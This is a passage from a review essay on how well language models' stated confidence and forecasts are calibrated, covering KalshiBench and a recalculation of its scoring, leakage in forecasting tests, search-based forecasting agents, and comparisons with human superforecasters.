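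The 11 models differed widely from one another. Michael and colleagues measured how much each model's overconfidence rose with difficulty. On their scale, 0 means that confidence falls as much as it should on harder questions, and 1 means that it doesn't fall at all. This interpretation holds when a model's guesses are close to the best possible, as most were. Claude Haiku 3 scored 0.996, with an average stated confidence of about 80% that barely changed with the margin. GPT-4o scored 0.60. The five models that the researchers class as reasoning models, which are trained to work through a problem at length before they answer, averaged 0.17, and DeepSeek-R1 scored only 0.05. Michael and colleagues call the hard-easy effect "powerful" in their abstract, which is true for the ordinary chat models, but the effect was small for the reasoning models on this test.

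The reasoning models may have memorised the life tables, which are public. Using another model as a judge, the researchers found strong signs of specific table values in 71.5% of DeepSeek-R1's responses, 71% of Gemini 2.5 Pro's, half of GPT-o3's and none of GPT-4o's. Using the tables is legitimate, as an actuary would do the same, but it gave these models evidence that wouldn't exist for most hidden answers. Claude Sonnet 3.7 provides the best check because it is a reasoning model but showed strong signs in only one response. On the 692 questions where the judge found no sign of the tables, it scored 0.18, about the same as on the full set. So at least one model could adjust its confidence to difficulty without reciting the table.

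Michael and colleagues registered their plan before collecting the data. The main change they made afterwards, which seems an improvement, was to score LifeEval guesses by the actuarial probability instead of simply right or wrong. They also dropped 54 responses in which a model said "maybe" or "I'm not sure". Dropping such responses would bias the results toward overconfidence if there were more of them. They call their finding of a hard-easy effect in AI novel, although Xu and colleagues had reported one the year before. LifeEval does add a difficulty scale that luck in the answers can't distort.

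The effect also appears in the five other question sets, though difficulty in those sets does depend on the answers. Across all six sets, including LifeEval, the models averaged 88% confidence and 79% accuracy. On logic puzzles from the American law-school entrance exam, GPT-4o was right 36% of the time with 86% confidence, and GPT-o3 was right 97% of the time with 82% confidence. Their confidence was similar despite the gap in accuracy, so GPT-4o was overconfident by about 50 points and GPT-o3 underconfident by 15.

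Something similar may have happened in the two quizzes that Cash and colleagues ran. GPT-4o predicted that it would get 78% of the trivia questions and 76% of the university questions right, but it got 63% and 54%. Its overconfidence grew mainly because its score fell while its prediction hardly changed. Claude Sonnet's predictions were just as steady, at 64% and 63%, while its accuracy was 73% and 64%, though Cash and colleagues switched from version 3.5 to 3.7 between the quizzes. Sonnet's near-perfect calibration on the university's hidden records could therefore reflect a habit of predicting about 64%, which happened to suit those questions, more than an accurate estimate of how much information it lacked. Two quizzes are too few to settle whether this is right, and Gemini doesn't fit the pattern. Its prediction fell from 67% to 59% while its accuracy rose from 45% to 56%, also across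 a change of version.

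## KalshiBench and stated probabilities for events after the training cutoff

Kalshi is an American exchange where people trade contracts on future events. A typical contract pays out if a named actor hosts an episode of *Saturday Night Live* this season, and pays nothing otherwise. The exchange settles each contract as "yes" or "no" under rules it states in advance, which gives researchers a large supply of dated questions with checked answers. Nel (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know?*, used these contracts to build KalshiBench, a test of models' confidence about events after their training cutoffs. It covers a much wider range of events than the football and Oscar tasks, and the models it tests are about two years newer.

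### The published results

Nel kept contracts that resolved after 1 October 2025, took at most two from any one series, and tested five models on 300 questions. The models were Claude Opus 4.5, DeepSeek-V3.2, Kimi-K2, Qwen3-235B and GPT-5.2 with extended reasoning. The prompt contained only the question and its description. Each model reasoned about the question, answered "yes" or "no", and gave a number from 0 to 100.

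The models answered 64% to 69% of the questions correctly, only slightly better than the 60% they would have scored by always answering "no". Expected calibration error ranged from 0.120 for Opus 4.5 to 0.395 for GPT-5.2. Only Opus 4.5 had a better Brier score (0.227) than a forecaster would have had by giving every question a 40% chance, the rate at which "yes" occurred (0.241).

Nel concluded that all five models were overconfident and that extended reasoning makes calibration worse. The suggested explanation is that a model reasoning at length gathers arguments for its first guess, which raises its confidence without making it more accurate.

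### Two meanings of one number

KalshiBench prompted models to state their confidence that the answer is "yes", so a model that answers "no" with 90% confidence should write 10. But the same prompt also included an instruction to be calibrated, which meant being correct about 70% of the time when 70% confident. That describes confidence in the chosen answer, and under this interpretation the model would write 90.

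GPT-5.2's figures evidently follow the second reading. It answered "no" to 231 questions (77%) but gave only one figure below 50%. Taken literally, its figures give "yes" an average probability of 80%. Opus 4.5 mostly followed the literal request, with 191 "no" answers and 177 figures below 50%. The other three models seem to have mixed the two readings.

The scoring treated every figure as the probability of "yes". Suppose a model answers "no", writes 90 to mean it is 90% sure, and the event doesn't happen. Its Brier penalty should be 0.01, but this scoring gives 0.81.

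Nel's appendix lists how many answers of each kind every model gave and the average figure in each ten-point bin, which is enough for a fairer comparison. The last two columns below are calculated from those tables and do not appear in the paper. The calculation keeps figures of 50% or more and subtracts lower ones from 100%, so a 20% chance of "yes" becomes 80% confidence in "no". This works for both readings of the prompt, except for the few replies where a model's answer and its figure contradict each other.

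| Model | ECE, literal reading | "No" answers | Figures below 50% | Accuracy | Confidence in chosen answer | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.120 | 191 | 177 | 69.3% | 73.8% | 4.5 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 0.284 | 204 | 42 | 64.3% | 73.6% | 9.3 |
| Kimi-K2 | 0.298 | 211 | 70 | 67.1% | 79.4% | 12.3 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0.395 | 231 | 1 | 65.3% | 80.1% | 14.8 |
| Qwen3-235B | 0.297 | 228 | 117 | 65.7% | 81.7% | 16.0 |

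(The bins omit one of DeepSeek's answers and three of Qwen's, probably because a figure of exactly 0% fell outside them. The calculation counts these four as fully confident. Kimi has only 292 answers.)

All five models still appear overconfident, but by much less than in the published figures, and GPT-5.2 is no longer much worse than the rest. With 300 questions, each gap has a margin of error of five or six points, so the differences between Kimi, GPT-5.2 and Qwen are too small to rank them, and the gap for Opus 4.5 could be due to chance.

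Opus 4.5 looks overconfident when it is most sure. It gave 56 events a probability below 10% or above 90%, and the outcome it rated more likely occurred in 43 of them (77%). Its average confidence in these cases was about 95%. Its overall average gap is smaller, at 4.5 points, because it was roughly right or slightly underconfident in some of the middle bins.

### What happens to ECE, the Brier score and the base-rate comparison

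The published ECE for Opus 4.5 is roughly sound because the model mostly gave the number the prompt asked for. GPT-5.2's published ECE doesn't measure calibration, because it compares the model's confidence in its chosen answer with how often "yes" occurred. GPT-5.2 gave 104 confidence figures above 90%, and only 34% of those questions resolved "yes", which Nel's table shows as a 62-point gap. But GPT-5.2 answered "yes" only 69 times in total, so at least 35 of those 104 figures, and probably far more, were for "no" answers.

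The correct ECE for GPT-5.2 can't be calculated because the tables don't show how many answers in each bin were right. It can't be lower than the overall gap between confidence and accuracy, so it is at least 0.148. Even 0.148 would be a poor result, but the correct value could be far below 0.395.

The Brier scores have the same problem. On the literal reading, the bins imply a score of about 0.43 for GPT-5.2, far worse than the 0.25 a model would get by answering 50% every time. If we read the figures as confidence in the chosen answer, and assume that GPT-5.2 was no more confident when right than when wrong, the score is about 0.27. GPT-5.2 would match the base rate's score of 0.241 if the correlation between its confidence and being right were about 0.2. DeepSeek would need a correlation of only about 0.1. The published tables don't show whether the models reached even these modest correlations.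 The finding that only one model beat the base rate is therefore too strong. Opus 4.5 beat it by a small margin, but whether the other four did is an open question.

There seems to be no published correction or reply. A later paper, *Can LLMs Predict the Future?* (Li, Li and Cong, 2026), cites the original result as showing that frontier models are overconfident and mostly do worse than the base rate.

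### Does reasoning harm calibration?

Even with perfect scoring, KalshiBench couldn't settle this question, because GPT-5.2 with extended reasoning differs from the other four models in training data, size and developer, and Nel didn't test GPT-5.2 with less reasoning. After the recalculation, there is also little difference left to explain.

A better test is to vary only the amount of reasoning while using the same model. *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026) did this with GPT-5 on 200 private multiple-choice questions. GPT-5's Brier score improved from 0.141 with low reasoning effort to 0.117 with the standard setting, and was 0.121 with high effort. Some of the improvement may come from answering more questions correctly, and most of the questions test calculation, spatial reasoning or recall. Still, Nel's conclusion implies the opposite result.

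*QuantSightBench* (2026) is closer to forecasting because models have to give a range that should contain some future number. With more reasoning, the share of Opus 4.5's ranges that contained the true value rose from about 65% to 73%, and its ranges also did better on a score that penalises both misses and width. Sonnet 4.5 improved by less. Even with more reasoning, GPT-5.1, Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro were still overconfident, giving ranges that were too narrow whether they were told to aim for 80%, 90% or 95% coverage. But in controlled comparisons, reasoning usually helps calibration a little, or at least doesn't hurt it.

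*ConfidenceBench* also has 50 questions that nobody could answer without having been there, such as the colour of a particular kiosk in Madrid on 1 April 2026. Each has four options, so a pure guess deserves 25% confidence. The stronger models mostly gave 25% but were right more often than that, so they were underconfident. Perhaps some options were more plausible than others (green kiosks may be more common than purple ones). With only 50 questions, this is weak evidence about how much relevant information the models had, but fairly good evidence that strong models can recognise when an answer would be a guess if the prompt makes the baseline obvious. Election and market questions have a less obvious baseline.

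### Asking for one unambiguous number

The simplest fix for Nel's prompt is to ask only for the probability that the event happens, without a yes/no answer. Researchers who want both can check that each answer agrees with its probability before scoring. In KalshiBench, counting the stated probabilities below 50% would have revealed the problem.

*Calibration Is Not Enough* (2026) found that rewording the request for an answer barely changed stated confidence, with a stability score of 0.986. Rewording the request for confidence, by changing the scale or replacing "confidence" with "certainty" or "probability", had a larger effect, lowering stability to 0.913. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) found that models state more confidence in an answer when the conversation presents it as their own than when it comes from the user. For some wrong answers, confidence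 was close to zero when the user had proposed them and as high as 60% when the model had. This is another reason to ask for the probability of an event before the model has given an answer, though neither paper tests that on future events.

Li and colleagues asked for a single probability. Their test is the closest to a rerun of KalshiBench with newer models, though its questions come from a different market, Polymarket. They sampled 3,000 resolved questions, half from before 2025 and half from after June 2025, and gave six models only the question.

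All four Claude models beat the base rate on the later half, with Brier scores between 0.183 and 0.192 compared with 0.216. Of the two older Qwen models, the larger one matched the base rate and the smaller one did worse. The newer Claude versions were no better than the older ones, and Opus 4.6 was slightly worse than Opus 4.1.

We can't compare these Brier scores directly with Opus 4.5's 0.227 on KalshiBench, because a smaller share of the Polymarket questions resolved "yes", which makes a low score easier to get. Compared with always forecasting the base rate of each question set, Opus 4.5 scored 0.014 better on KalshiBench and the Claude models scored 0.024 to 0.033 better on Polymarket. Both gains are small, roughly as one would expect from models working from memory.

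Li and colleagues' decomposition of Opus's Brier score is more informative about calibration. On the later questions, the miscalibration term was 0.012, which corresponds to a typical gap of about 11 points between the stated probability and how often the events happened. The resolution term, which measures how well Opus separated likely events from unlikely ones (higher is better), was 0.034. On the earlier questions, resolution was higher (0.048), but so was miscalibration (0.023). Opus was therefore better calibrated on the later events, which it knew less about, but worse at telling which of them would happen.

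### What counts as a question

Some of the errors in KalshiBench may have little to do with the future. Kota (2026), in *Design and Evaluation of Multi-Agent AI Oracle Systems for Prediction Market Resolution*, gave three models questions from the same collection together with news articles published up to a day after each contract resolved. The task was to say what had happened, and each model alone was still right only 81% to 82% of the time. (Kota writes that Nel's models had used web search, but Nel's paper describes a prompt with no search results.)

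Many of the mistakes came from the wording of the question or from articles missing from the search results. One question asked whether "Star" appears on a Taylor Swift album, meaning the word in the lyrics, and one model looked for a performer of that name. Another asked whether the S&P 500 index would pass a certain level during 2025. The search had returned only forecasts from 2023 and 2024, and all three models answered "no" because no source reported that the index had passed that level. The index did pass it, but the sources were too old to report the outcome either way.

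If models misread some questions even when given the news, they presumably misread some without it. A confident error of this kind counts as overconfidence about the future, although the model was overconfident about what the question meant. Nobody has measured how much of the gap this explains.

Kota also found that the 1,189 questions used in that experiment came from only 703 distinct markets, because one market often produces several yes/no questions. Outcomes within a market tend to be related, so the questions provide less evidence than the same number of independent ones would. Nel's limit of two per series reduces this problem without removing it. Paleka, Goel and colleagues (2025) describe an extreme case in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters*. In a test about American politics in 2025, a model that bets everything on one winner of the 2024 election would score very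 well half the time and very badly the other half, and neither score would be much evidence of its calibration.

### Keeping the outcome out of the test

Forecasting tests usually keep only questions that resolved after the training cutoff, so that the model hasn't already read the answers. When several models share one boundary, it should follow the latest cutoff among them, but Li and colleagues used the earliest for all their Claude models. According to their paper, Sonnet 4.6 has a cutoff of January 2026, so about two in five of its "post-cutoff" questions had resolved before its training data ended. Sonnet 4.6 did no better than Sonnet 4.5 on the later questions, so the mistake probably didn't inflate its score much. Opus 4.1, which had the best score of the six models, isn't affected because its cutoff is March 2025.

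*BioStudyBench* (2026), a test on biomedical research, follows the stricter rule. Every task comes from a paper that first became public after June 2026, the training cutoff of Claude Opus 5.5, the newest model tested. Papers were dated by their earliest appearance anywhere, which excluded 95 candidates that had circulated earlier as preprints.

Developers' stated cutoffs are approximate. *LLMLagBench* (2025) found that several models have more than one partial cutoff, possibly because later stages of training add newer text. GPT-4o may also have seen text from after its official cutoff of October 2023. When a prompt told it that its cutoff was November, it correctly dated a meeting between Joe Biden and Xi Jinping to 15 November. Paleka and colleagues, who report this example, note that the model might have guessed, because people were already discussing the visit in October. They recommend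 leaving a buffer of a few months after the stated cutoff or, for a strict bound, using only questions that resolve after the model's release.

Date filters don't remove questions whose answers can be inferred from their inclusion in the test. Paleka and colleagues give the example of someone in 2025 testing a model on a 2021 question about whether Queen Elizabeth would live to be 100. She would have turned 100 in 2026, so if the question already has an answer in 2025, the answer must be "no". They found that at least 3.8% of the questions in one forecasting dataset, and at least 10% in another, had answers that could be inferred this way. Nel began with contracts that had already resolved, and none of the filtering steps in the paper removes contracts that settled before their deadline. The remedy is to keep a question only if every possible answer could have been confirmed by the time of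 the test.

*Simulated Ignorance Fails* (2026) concluded that researchers can't test forecasting on old questions by telling a model to ignore everything after a certain date. It used nine models and 470 questions from the forecasting site Metaculus to test whether models given this instruction would do equally well on questions from before and after their real cutoffs.

Comparing scores before and after the cutoff is also a common way to look for leakage, but Zhang and Stadie (2026), in *Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting*, show that it is unreliable. They scored five leading models only on questions that resolved at least 30 days after each model's cutoff, so none could have memorised an outcome. Four of the five still did significantly better on the older questions, a pattern that auditors take for leakage. This is probably because, even without leakage, a model's training data is more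 informative about the months just after its cutoff than about later ones. The same objection partly applies to the simulated-ignorance experiment. Equal scores don't prove that a test is clean either, so the similar scores that Li and colleagues found before and after their boundary are only weak evidence against leakage.

Zhang and Stadie also work out how much a partial leak is worth. Suppose that an honest forecast is $p$, the outcome is $y$ (0 or 1), and leaked information moves the forecast a fraction $w$ of the way towards the outcome. The remaining error is $(1-w)(p-y)$, so the Brier score falls from $(p-y)^2$ to

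$$(1-w)^2(p-y)^2.$$

A model that gives 40% to an event that happens has a Brier score of 0.36. If partly remembering an article about the outcome moves its forecast halfway to certainty, to 70%, the score falls to 0.09, which is three quarters of the improvement it would get from knowing the answer. This leakage helps most on surprising outcomes, where the forecast would otherwise be furthest off. One suggested way to measure it is to look for a sudden jump in error exactly at the cutoff. Another is to compare the model with a similar one whose training ended earlier.

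Leakage is probably a smaller problem for KalshiBench than the prompt is. The models answered 64% to 69% of the questions correctly, and they would have scored far higher if they had memorized many of the outcomes.

The surest protection against leaked outcomes is to collect the forecasts before the events take place. *FIFA World Cup 2026 as a Contamination-Free Benchmark for LLM Forecasting Agents* (2026) did this with four models and the tournament's 104 matches. The models made similar predictions but differed sharply in calibration, which gives some support to Nel's broader point that models with nearly equal accuracy can differ a lot in how reliable their stated confidence is.

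## Forecasting systems that search for evidence before they answer

The models in KalshiBench answered from memory. Several companies now sell forecasting systems in which the same kind of model researches the question first. Alexander (2026), in *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, asked one from the company FutureSearch how likely it was that the rate of colds in the United States would halve by 2040. Within two minutes the system had started three helper programs and read 16 websites. After five minutes, at a cost of $8, it answered 7% and cited 212 sources. A rival system from Preseen gave 8.8%, and a human superforecaster, someone with an outstanding record in forecasting tournaments, gave 5–10%.

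The agreement is reassuring but says little about calibration, because all three could be making the same mistake.

### From a question to a probability

*AIA Forecaster* (Alur, Stadie and colleagues, 2025) describes a system from the investment firm Bridgewater in which several copies of a language model work on the same question separately. Each copy chooses its own search terms and uses what it finds to choose the next search. In the system described in *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* (Kevin Murphy, 2026), the model also updates a written record after each search, with its current probability, the evidence for and against, and the questions still open. The record improved forecasts made with two Gemini models but not those made with GPT-5.4.

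How much searching helps a forecast depends on the quality of the search. On ForecastBench questions taken from prediction markets, search improved the Bridgewater system's Brier score from 0.116 to 0.085 when the model couldn't see the market price. A cruder method, in which the model wrote three queries in advance and couldn't follow up, made almost no difference with one of the two search providers tested. *Benchmarking Forecasting Agents on Yesterday's Tomorrows* (Wang, Wang and Deng, 2026), a newer comparison, found that search improved the Brier scores of all eight models.

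Next, the system looks for a base rate and for arguments on both sides. Metaculus, which runs tournaments for AI systems, publishes the prompt it gives its own bots. Before stating a probability, a bot must write down the time left, the outcome if nothing changes, a scenario that ends in "no" and a scenario that ends in "yes". Metaculus also instructs the bot to put extra weight on the status quo, because "the world changes slowly most of the time".

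Each copy of the model then gives its own probability, and the system combines them. In the Bridgewater system, a supervisor (another copy of the model) reads all the copies' reasoning, identifies disagreements and runs more searches to settle them, often by checking a fact or looking up a base rate. When Alur and colleagues asked a model only to weigh the forecasts and choose a final number, it did worse than a plain average because it gave outliers too much weight. Murphy tried a version of the supervisor and found that it also did worse than averaging.

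### Which steps can correct overconfidence

Starting from a base rate can keep a model's forecast from moving too far after it reads ten articles about one dramatic possibility, and writing out a scenario for the opposite outcome should do the same. But the direct evidence for these habits is weak. Metaculus' *What AI forecasting strategy works best* (2026) compared the methods of about 40 bots with their tournament scores. The correlation with score was 0.02 for explicit base rates and −0.07 for self-criticism. None of the 33 features in the survey had a statistically significant link to score after Metaculus corrected for testing so many. The bots also differed in many other ways, so a useful habit could easily have gone unnoticed.

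The case for averaging is stronger because part of it is arithmetic. If $K$ runs give probabilities $p_k$ with average $\bar p$, and the outcome is $o$ (0 or 1), then

$$\frac{1}{K}\sum_k (p_k-o)^2 = (\bar p-o)^2 + \frac{1}{K}\sum_k (p_k-\bar p)^2.$$

The left side is the Brier score of a typical run. The first term on the right is the score of the average forecast, and the second is the spread among the runs, which can't be negative. The average forecast therefore never scores worse than a typical run, and it improves on one most when the runs disagree.

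One of Murphy's examples shows how much averaging helps. The question was whether the website WorldAtlas would display the name "Gulf of America" by July 2025, and it didn't. Five runs gave an average forecast of 57%, with a standard deviation of 20 points. The average scored 0.32, a typical run about 0.36, and the best run 0.08. The best run's forecast fell to 5% after a first search, rose to 65% when the model found the executive order renaming the gulf, and stayed there for seven steps. The model combined two facts it already had only when it wrote its final answer. The site used fixed map images, and somebody would have to redraw them by hand. It submitted 28%. The other four runs didn't make this connection, so averaging diluted the better forecast.

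A system can also become overconfident by counting the same evidence repeatedly. Murphy tested a method that used Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising probabilities, to combine a model's ratings of how well each batch of search results fitted a "yes" and a "no". The method was most accurate when it counted each batch at only 35% of its rated strength, probably because news articles repeat one another, so at full strength one fact could move the forecast several times. Even then, it did worse than letting the model write its own probability after each search.

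Averaging can also make a forecast too cautious. If five forecasters each say 70% based on different evidence, all the evidence together may justify 85%, but their average is still 70%. Some systems therefore push the final forecast away from 50%, a step called extremising. One common version raises the odds to a fixed power. With a power of √3, a forecast of 60% becomes 67% and one of 90% becomes 98%.

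Alur and colleagues consider a correction of this kind essential. They argue that language models hedge, giving perhaps 60% to an event that deserves 85%, and they suspect that training on human ratings of answers is the cause. The results from 2026 are less favourable. In *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts* (2026), the √3 correction made the Brier score slightly worse, from 0.1517 to 0.1542. Murphy found no clear overall gain from recalibrating Gemini 3.1 Pro, although recalibration had slightly improved an open model, Kimi K2.5, in preliminary tests. In the Metaculus survey, bots that extremised tended to score lower, but the correlation of −0.30 could be due to chance. Hedging seems to vary between models and systems, so a fixed correction can make forecasts less accurate where there is no hedging.

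### Bots against professionals in FutureEval

FutureEval is the Metaculus tournament series in which bots and professional forecasters answer the same questions about future events. The bots can't see the professionals' forecasts. To compare them, Metaculus combines the forecasts of ten professionals into one team forecast and those of the ten best bots into another, using the median for yes/no questions. In spring 2026, it chose the ten bots by their scores on questions the professionals hadn't answered, so luck on the shared questions couldn't affect which bots were chosen.

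On a yes/no question, the head-to-head score is

$$100 \times \ln\frac{b}{h},$$

where $b$ is the probability that the bots gave to what actually happened and $h$ is the probability that the humans gave to it. Zero is a tie, and a negative score means the humans did better. The last column of the table gives a rough translation: it shows what probability for the actual outcome would produce each score if the humans had given it 70%.

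| Season | Bot team's average score | 95% interval | Bots' equivalent of a human 70% |
|---|---|---|---|
| July–September 2024 | −11.3 | −21.8 to −0.7 | 62.5% |
| October–December 2024 | −8.9 | −18.8 to 1.0 | 64.0% |
| January–March 2025 | −17.7 | −28.3 to −7.0 | 58.6% |
| April–June 2025 | −20.03 | −28.63 to −11.41 | 57.3% |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | −4.87 to 2.37 | 69.1% |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | about −6.5 to 6.0 | 69.8% |

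Metaculus' *FutureEval Spring Results* gives the intervals up to spring 2026, and Wilson's (2026) *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* gives the summer score. The summer interval is calculated from Wilson's p-value of 0.935, which means that if the teams were equally good, luck would produce a gap at least this large in about 94% of such tournaments. The result doesn't show that they are equally good, because either side could be ahead by about six points, which is roughly four percentage points on a 70% forecast. The improvement since 2025 is much too large to be luck, but the change from spring to summer could easily be luck (p = 0.784).

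The result also applies only to the best bots. A team of all 274 scored −12.08, about as far behind the professionals as the top ten had been in 2024. Averaging removes errors that differ between bots but leaves those that most of them share, and the median of 274 bots is set mainly by the mediocre majority. In spring, the best bot alone scored −4.51 and teams of two to ten scored around −2, while teams of 30 or more did clearly worse.

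Individual professionals still had an edge over the bots in the summer. Four of the ten beat every bot, and professionals took six of the top ten places, down from nine in spring.

The spring professionals outscored the bots on 64% of the questions but finished almost level with them, because many of the bots' wins were larger. This can happen when one team makes bolder forecasts than the other. The bolder team gains a little each time it is right and loses a lot when it is wrong, and if it is well calibrated, the gains outweigh the losses. The head-to-head score doesn't measure calibration alone, so it can't show which team was better calibrated. Like the Brier score, it mixes calibration with discrimination.

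### ForecastBench and its 2024 superforecasters

The best-known claim that AI has caught up with experts comes from the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*, published in July 2026. ForecastBench combines dataset questions, drawn from regularly updated figures such as share prices and economic statistics, with market questions, drawn from forecasting sites and prediction markets. Many of the market questions are about one-off events.

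ForecastBench reports accuracy as an index, which Murphy gives as

$$100 \times \left(1-\sqrt{\text{Brier score}}\right).$$

Harford (2026), in *AI can forecast the future. Should we let it?*, reports forecasting scores from the autumn on a scale where a perfect forecaster scores 100 and one who always says 50% scores 50. Superforecasters scored 68.9, the best specialised AI systems 68.8, ordinary people 62.8 and language models without special tuning a little over 61. The top two scores both correspond to a Brier score of about 0.097.

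In July, a system from Cassi AI ranked first. It breaks a question into smaller ones, searches for recent information, collects forecasts from several models and uses another model to analyse their reasoning. A one-sided test of whether it differed from the superforecasters gave a p-value of 0.41. The p-values were 0.16 and 0.15 for two systems from xAI, and 0.14 for one from Google DeepMind. None of these is strong evidence of a difference, but the last three don't rule out a moderate one. Cassi's system was also the first AI system to rank above the superforecasters' median on market questions.

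The human forecasts are the weak point of this comparison. The institute last collected superforecasters' predictions in 2024, so the humans and the current AI systems answered different questions. A statistical model adjusts for the questions' difficulty, but the institute warns that this adjustment becomes less reliable over time. It planned a new round with superforecasters for autumn 2026. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* (2026) adds that the superforecasters worked mostly alone and rarely updated their forecasts, although they do better in teams. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' predictions, so it has an interest in the outcome, but its point about teams is based on randomised trials.

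Good Judgment also objects that AI systems may be copying market prices, which many of them see when they answer market questions. Dominus (2026), in *The Copier Line*, compared forecasters' scores with the prices they had been given. Of the 527 forecasters tested by August, 442 did worse than the price, and none demonstrably beat it after allowing for the number of tests. Cassi's system and the superforecaster median came closest. A system that repeats a well-calibrated price will look well calibrated, but it may not be when it has no price to repeat.

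Alur and colleagues had similarly claimed parity in 2025. The Bridgewater system scored 0.108 on an earlier set of ForecastBench questions, against 0.111 for the superforecasters. On harder questions from busy markets, it scored 0.126 and the market price scored 0.111.

### Equal scores can hide different calibration

Splitting the Brier score into its parts shows calibration separately. *Evaluating Strategic Reasoning in Forecasting Agents* (Liptay, Schwarz and colleagues, 2026) reports this split for BTF-2 (Bench to the Future 2), a test with 1,417 questions about events between October and December 2025. For each question, the researchers saved about 10,000 web pages at the time, so that systems can search them later without finding out what happened. They tested models whose training ended before October 2025. Claude Opus 4.7, which has a later cutoff, seemed to draw on information it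 shouldn't have had.

The table covers the 1,367 questions on which Liptay and colleagues compared all these systems. Lower miscalibration and higher resolution are better. The typical gap is the square root of the miscalibration term, in percentage points.

| Forecaster | Brier score | Miscalibration | Typical gap | Resolution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FutureSearch's best system | 0.119 | 0.002 | 4 | 0.081 |
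| Average of four agents | 0.125 | 0.007 | 8 | 0.081 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.130 | 0.005 | 7 | 0.075 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.141 | 0.012 | 11 | 0.069 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.152 | 0.010 | 10 | 0.056 |

Averaging four agents' forecasts improved on Opus alone only because resolution improved, while calibration got slightly worse. FutureSearch's system had the same resolution as that average, so nearly all of its advantage over the average came from better calibration. Grok 4.20, which completed only 1,300 questions, had the worst Brier score (0.165) but a miscalibration term of 0.003. Its probabilities were trustworthy but less informative. Similar overall scores therefore don't establish similar calibration, or the reverse.

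The paper's reliability curves, which plot how often events happened against the forecast probability, show a similar pattern. The FutureSearch system's curve stayed close to the diagonal, which marks perfect calibration. Events happened less often than Opus, Gemini and GPT-5.4 forecast, so their curves sagged further below the diagonal, much as the curves of human crowds do.

Calibration also depended on whether the models did their own research. When Liptay and colleagues gave them research summaries instead of letting them search, Opus's miscalibration term tripled to 0.015, GPT-5.4's rose from 0.010 to 0.026 and Grok's from 0.003 to 0.020, while Gemini's stayed at 0.012. The researchers don't know why, but one possibility is that an agent that runs its own searches also learns what it failed to find, which a summary usually leaves out.

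All five authors work at FutureSearch, a company that sells forecasts and whose own system came first. They acknowledge that they may have fitted the system too closely to these questions, which would make its calibration look better than it is. The comparison among other companies' models is less affected by this possible overfitting and by the authors' conflict of interest.

### The New York ballots and other cases of distrusted reasoning

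Expert human forecasters reviewed 130 of the Opus agent's worst forecasts on BTF-2 and found serious reasoning errors in 24. One type of error was reaching a good forecast and then retreating to a more cautious one. FutureSearch's *Some rare examples of AIs being underconfident* (2026) describes the clearest case. The agent was asked whether more than 1.3 million people would vote in New York's 2025 mayoral election. It found that 1.1 million had voted in the primary and that general elections usually drew 1.22 times as many voters, which gives 1.34 million. It then called the ratio "unstable across cycles" and forecast 25%, but more than 2 million people voted.

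The agent was right to discount the ratio, which turned out to be about 1.8. An estimate only 3% above the threshold doesn't justify a probability much above 50%, and an unstable ratio is a reason to move closer to 50%. But the agent ended up 75% confident in "no", the opposite of what its own calculation suggested. "Underconfident" therefore describes how it treated its reasoning better than it describes its forecast.

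The same is true of two of the other examples. The agent worked out how the United Nations Security Council might pass a ceasefire resolution without an American veto but gave this an 8% chance, and the Council passed one that way. It noted the pressure for direct contact between the American and Venezuelan governments but gave this a 10% chance, and the presidents spoke. A fourth example shows ordinary overconfidence. The agent gave an 85% chance that the Argentine peso would fall by at least 8%, and it fell by about 5%.

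These cases show that the failure exists but not how common it is. The reviewers chose forecasts that had gone badly, and even with a perfectly calibrated forecaster, one in four events given a 25% chance will happen. If the sagging curves are typical of the agent, it made the opposite error on average, giving unlikely events slightly too much probability. In *Tetlock Among the Machines*, de Neufville (2026), a human forecaster who works with Preseen, says one fault of current agents is excessive confidence in their own reasoning.

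Two cases in the paper show how an agent can give evidence too much or too little weight. Nigerian university lecturers had begun a short strike, and their union's president said the next one would be "total". The agent put the chance of a new strike at 72%, even though it had read that the union would meet again before deciding. There was no new strike. In Brazil, a recycling bill had been scheduled many times without a vote, and the agent gave it a 30% chance of passing. None of its 17 searches mentioned the climate summit that Brazil was about to host, which gave the government a reason to pass the bill quickly. In a second run, the agent found the summit but raised its forecast only to 35%. The bill passed, and FutureSearch's own system had given it a 70% chance.

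FutureSearch's system stood out most for how often it considered what might be missing in its written explanations. A Gemini model ranked ten forecasting habits by their prominence in each explanation. One habit was the pre-mortem, which means imagining that the forecast has failed and asking why. It ranked in the top three in 37.8% of explanations from FutureSearch's system, compared with 9.5% for Opus, 6.8% for GPT-5.4 and 4.3% for Gemini. FutureSearch's *Measuring one way AIs lack self-awareness* (2026) says that the company doesn't know whether the habit causes the better forecasts. The system's explanations also follow a set layout with a section for the strongest arguments on each side, so part of the difference may be due to formatting. A fair test would compare the same system with and without the pre-mortem.

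### Questions with little or no feedback

Most of these results come from questions that resolve within months. The BTF-2 questions took at most eleven weeks, and the spring FutureEval questions took a few months. Checking whether forecasts of 7% are accurate takes about a hundred of them, of which roughly seven should come true. For events in 2040, nobody can start counting for 14 years, and by then the system that made the forecasts will be obsolete. Any correction that developers fit to short-range outcomes may also be wrong at long range, because the status quo has more time to change.

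A conditional forecast, such as what will happen to the economy if a certain party wins, can be scored only if the condition is met. According to Alexander's later essay, *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (2026), the Forecasting Research Institute had tested AI systems on conditional questions about a year earlier and found that they did significantly worse than on ordinary ones. The experts he spoke to expected gradual improvement and thought that AI was still behind the best superforecasters on such questions.

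Causal questions are harder still, because nobody can observe how the economy would have performed under the other party. The institute is using *Freeciv*, a computer strategy game, as a substitute for the real world. Researchers can reload a saved game, change one decision and see what follows, which gives them a correct answer to score against.

Forecasts of AI progress do get feedback, and Alexander reports that both human and AI forecasters have repeatedly underestimated it. In summer 2026, they gave a 5% chance that AI would solve one of the Millennium Prize problems in mathematics that year, and AI solved one. A well-calibrated forecaster could miss like this once, but wouldn't keep missing in the same direction. Some of the experts he consulted doubt that AI questions pose a special problem.

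## Hidden chess pieces and other people's survey answers

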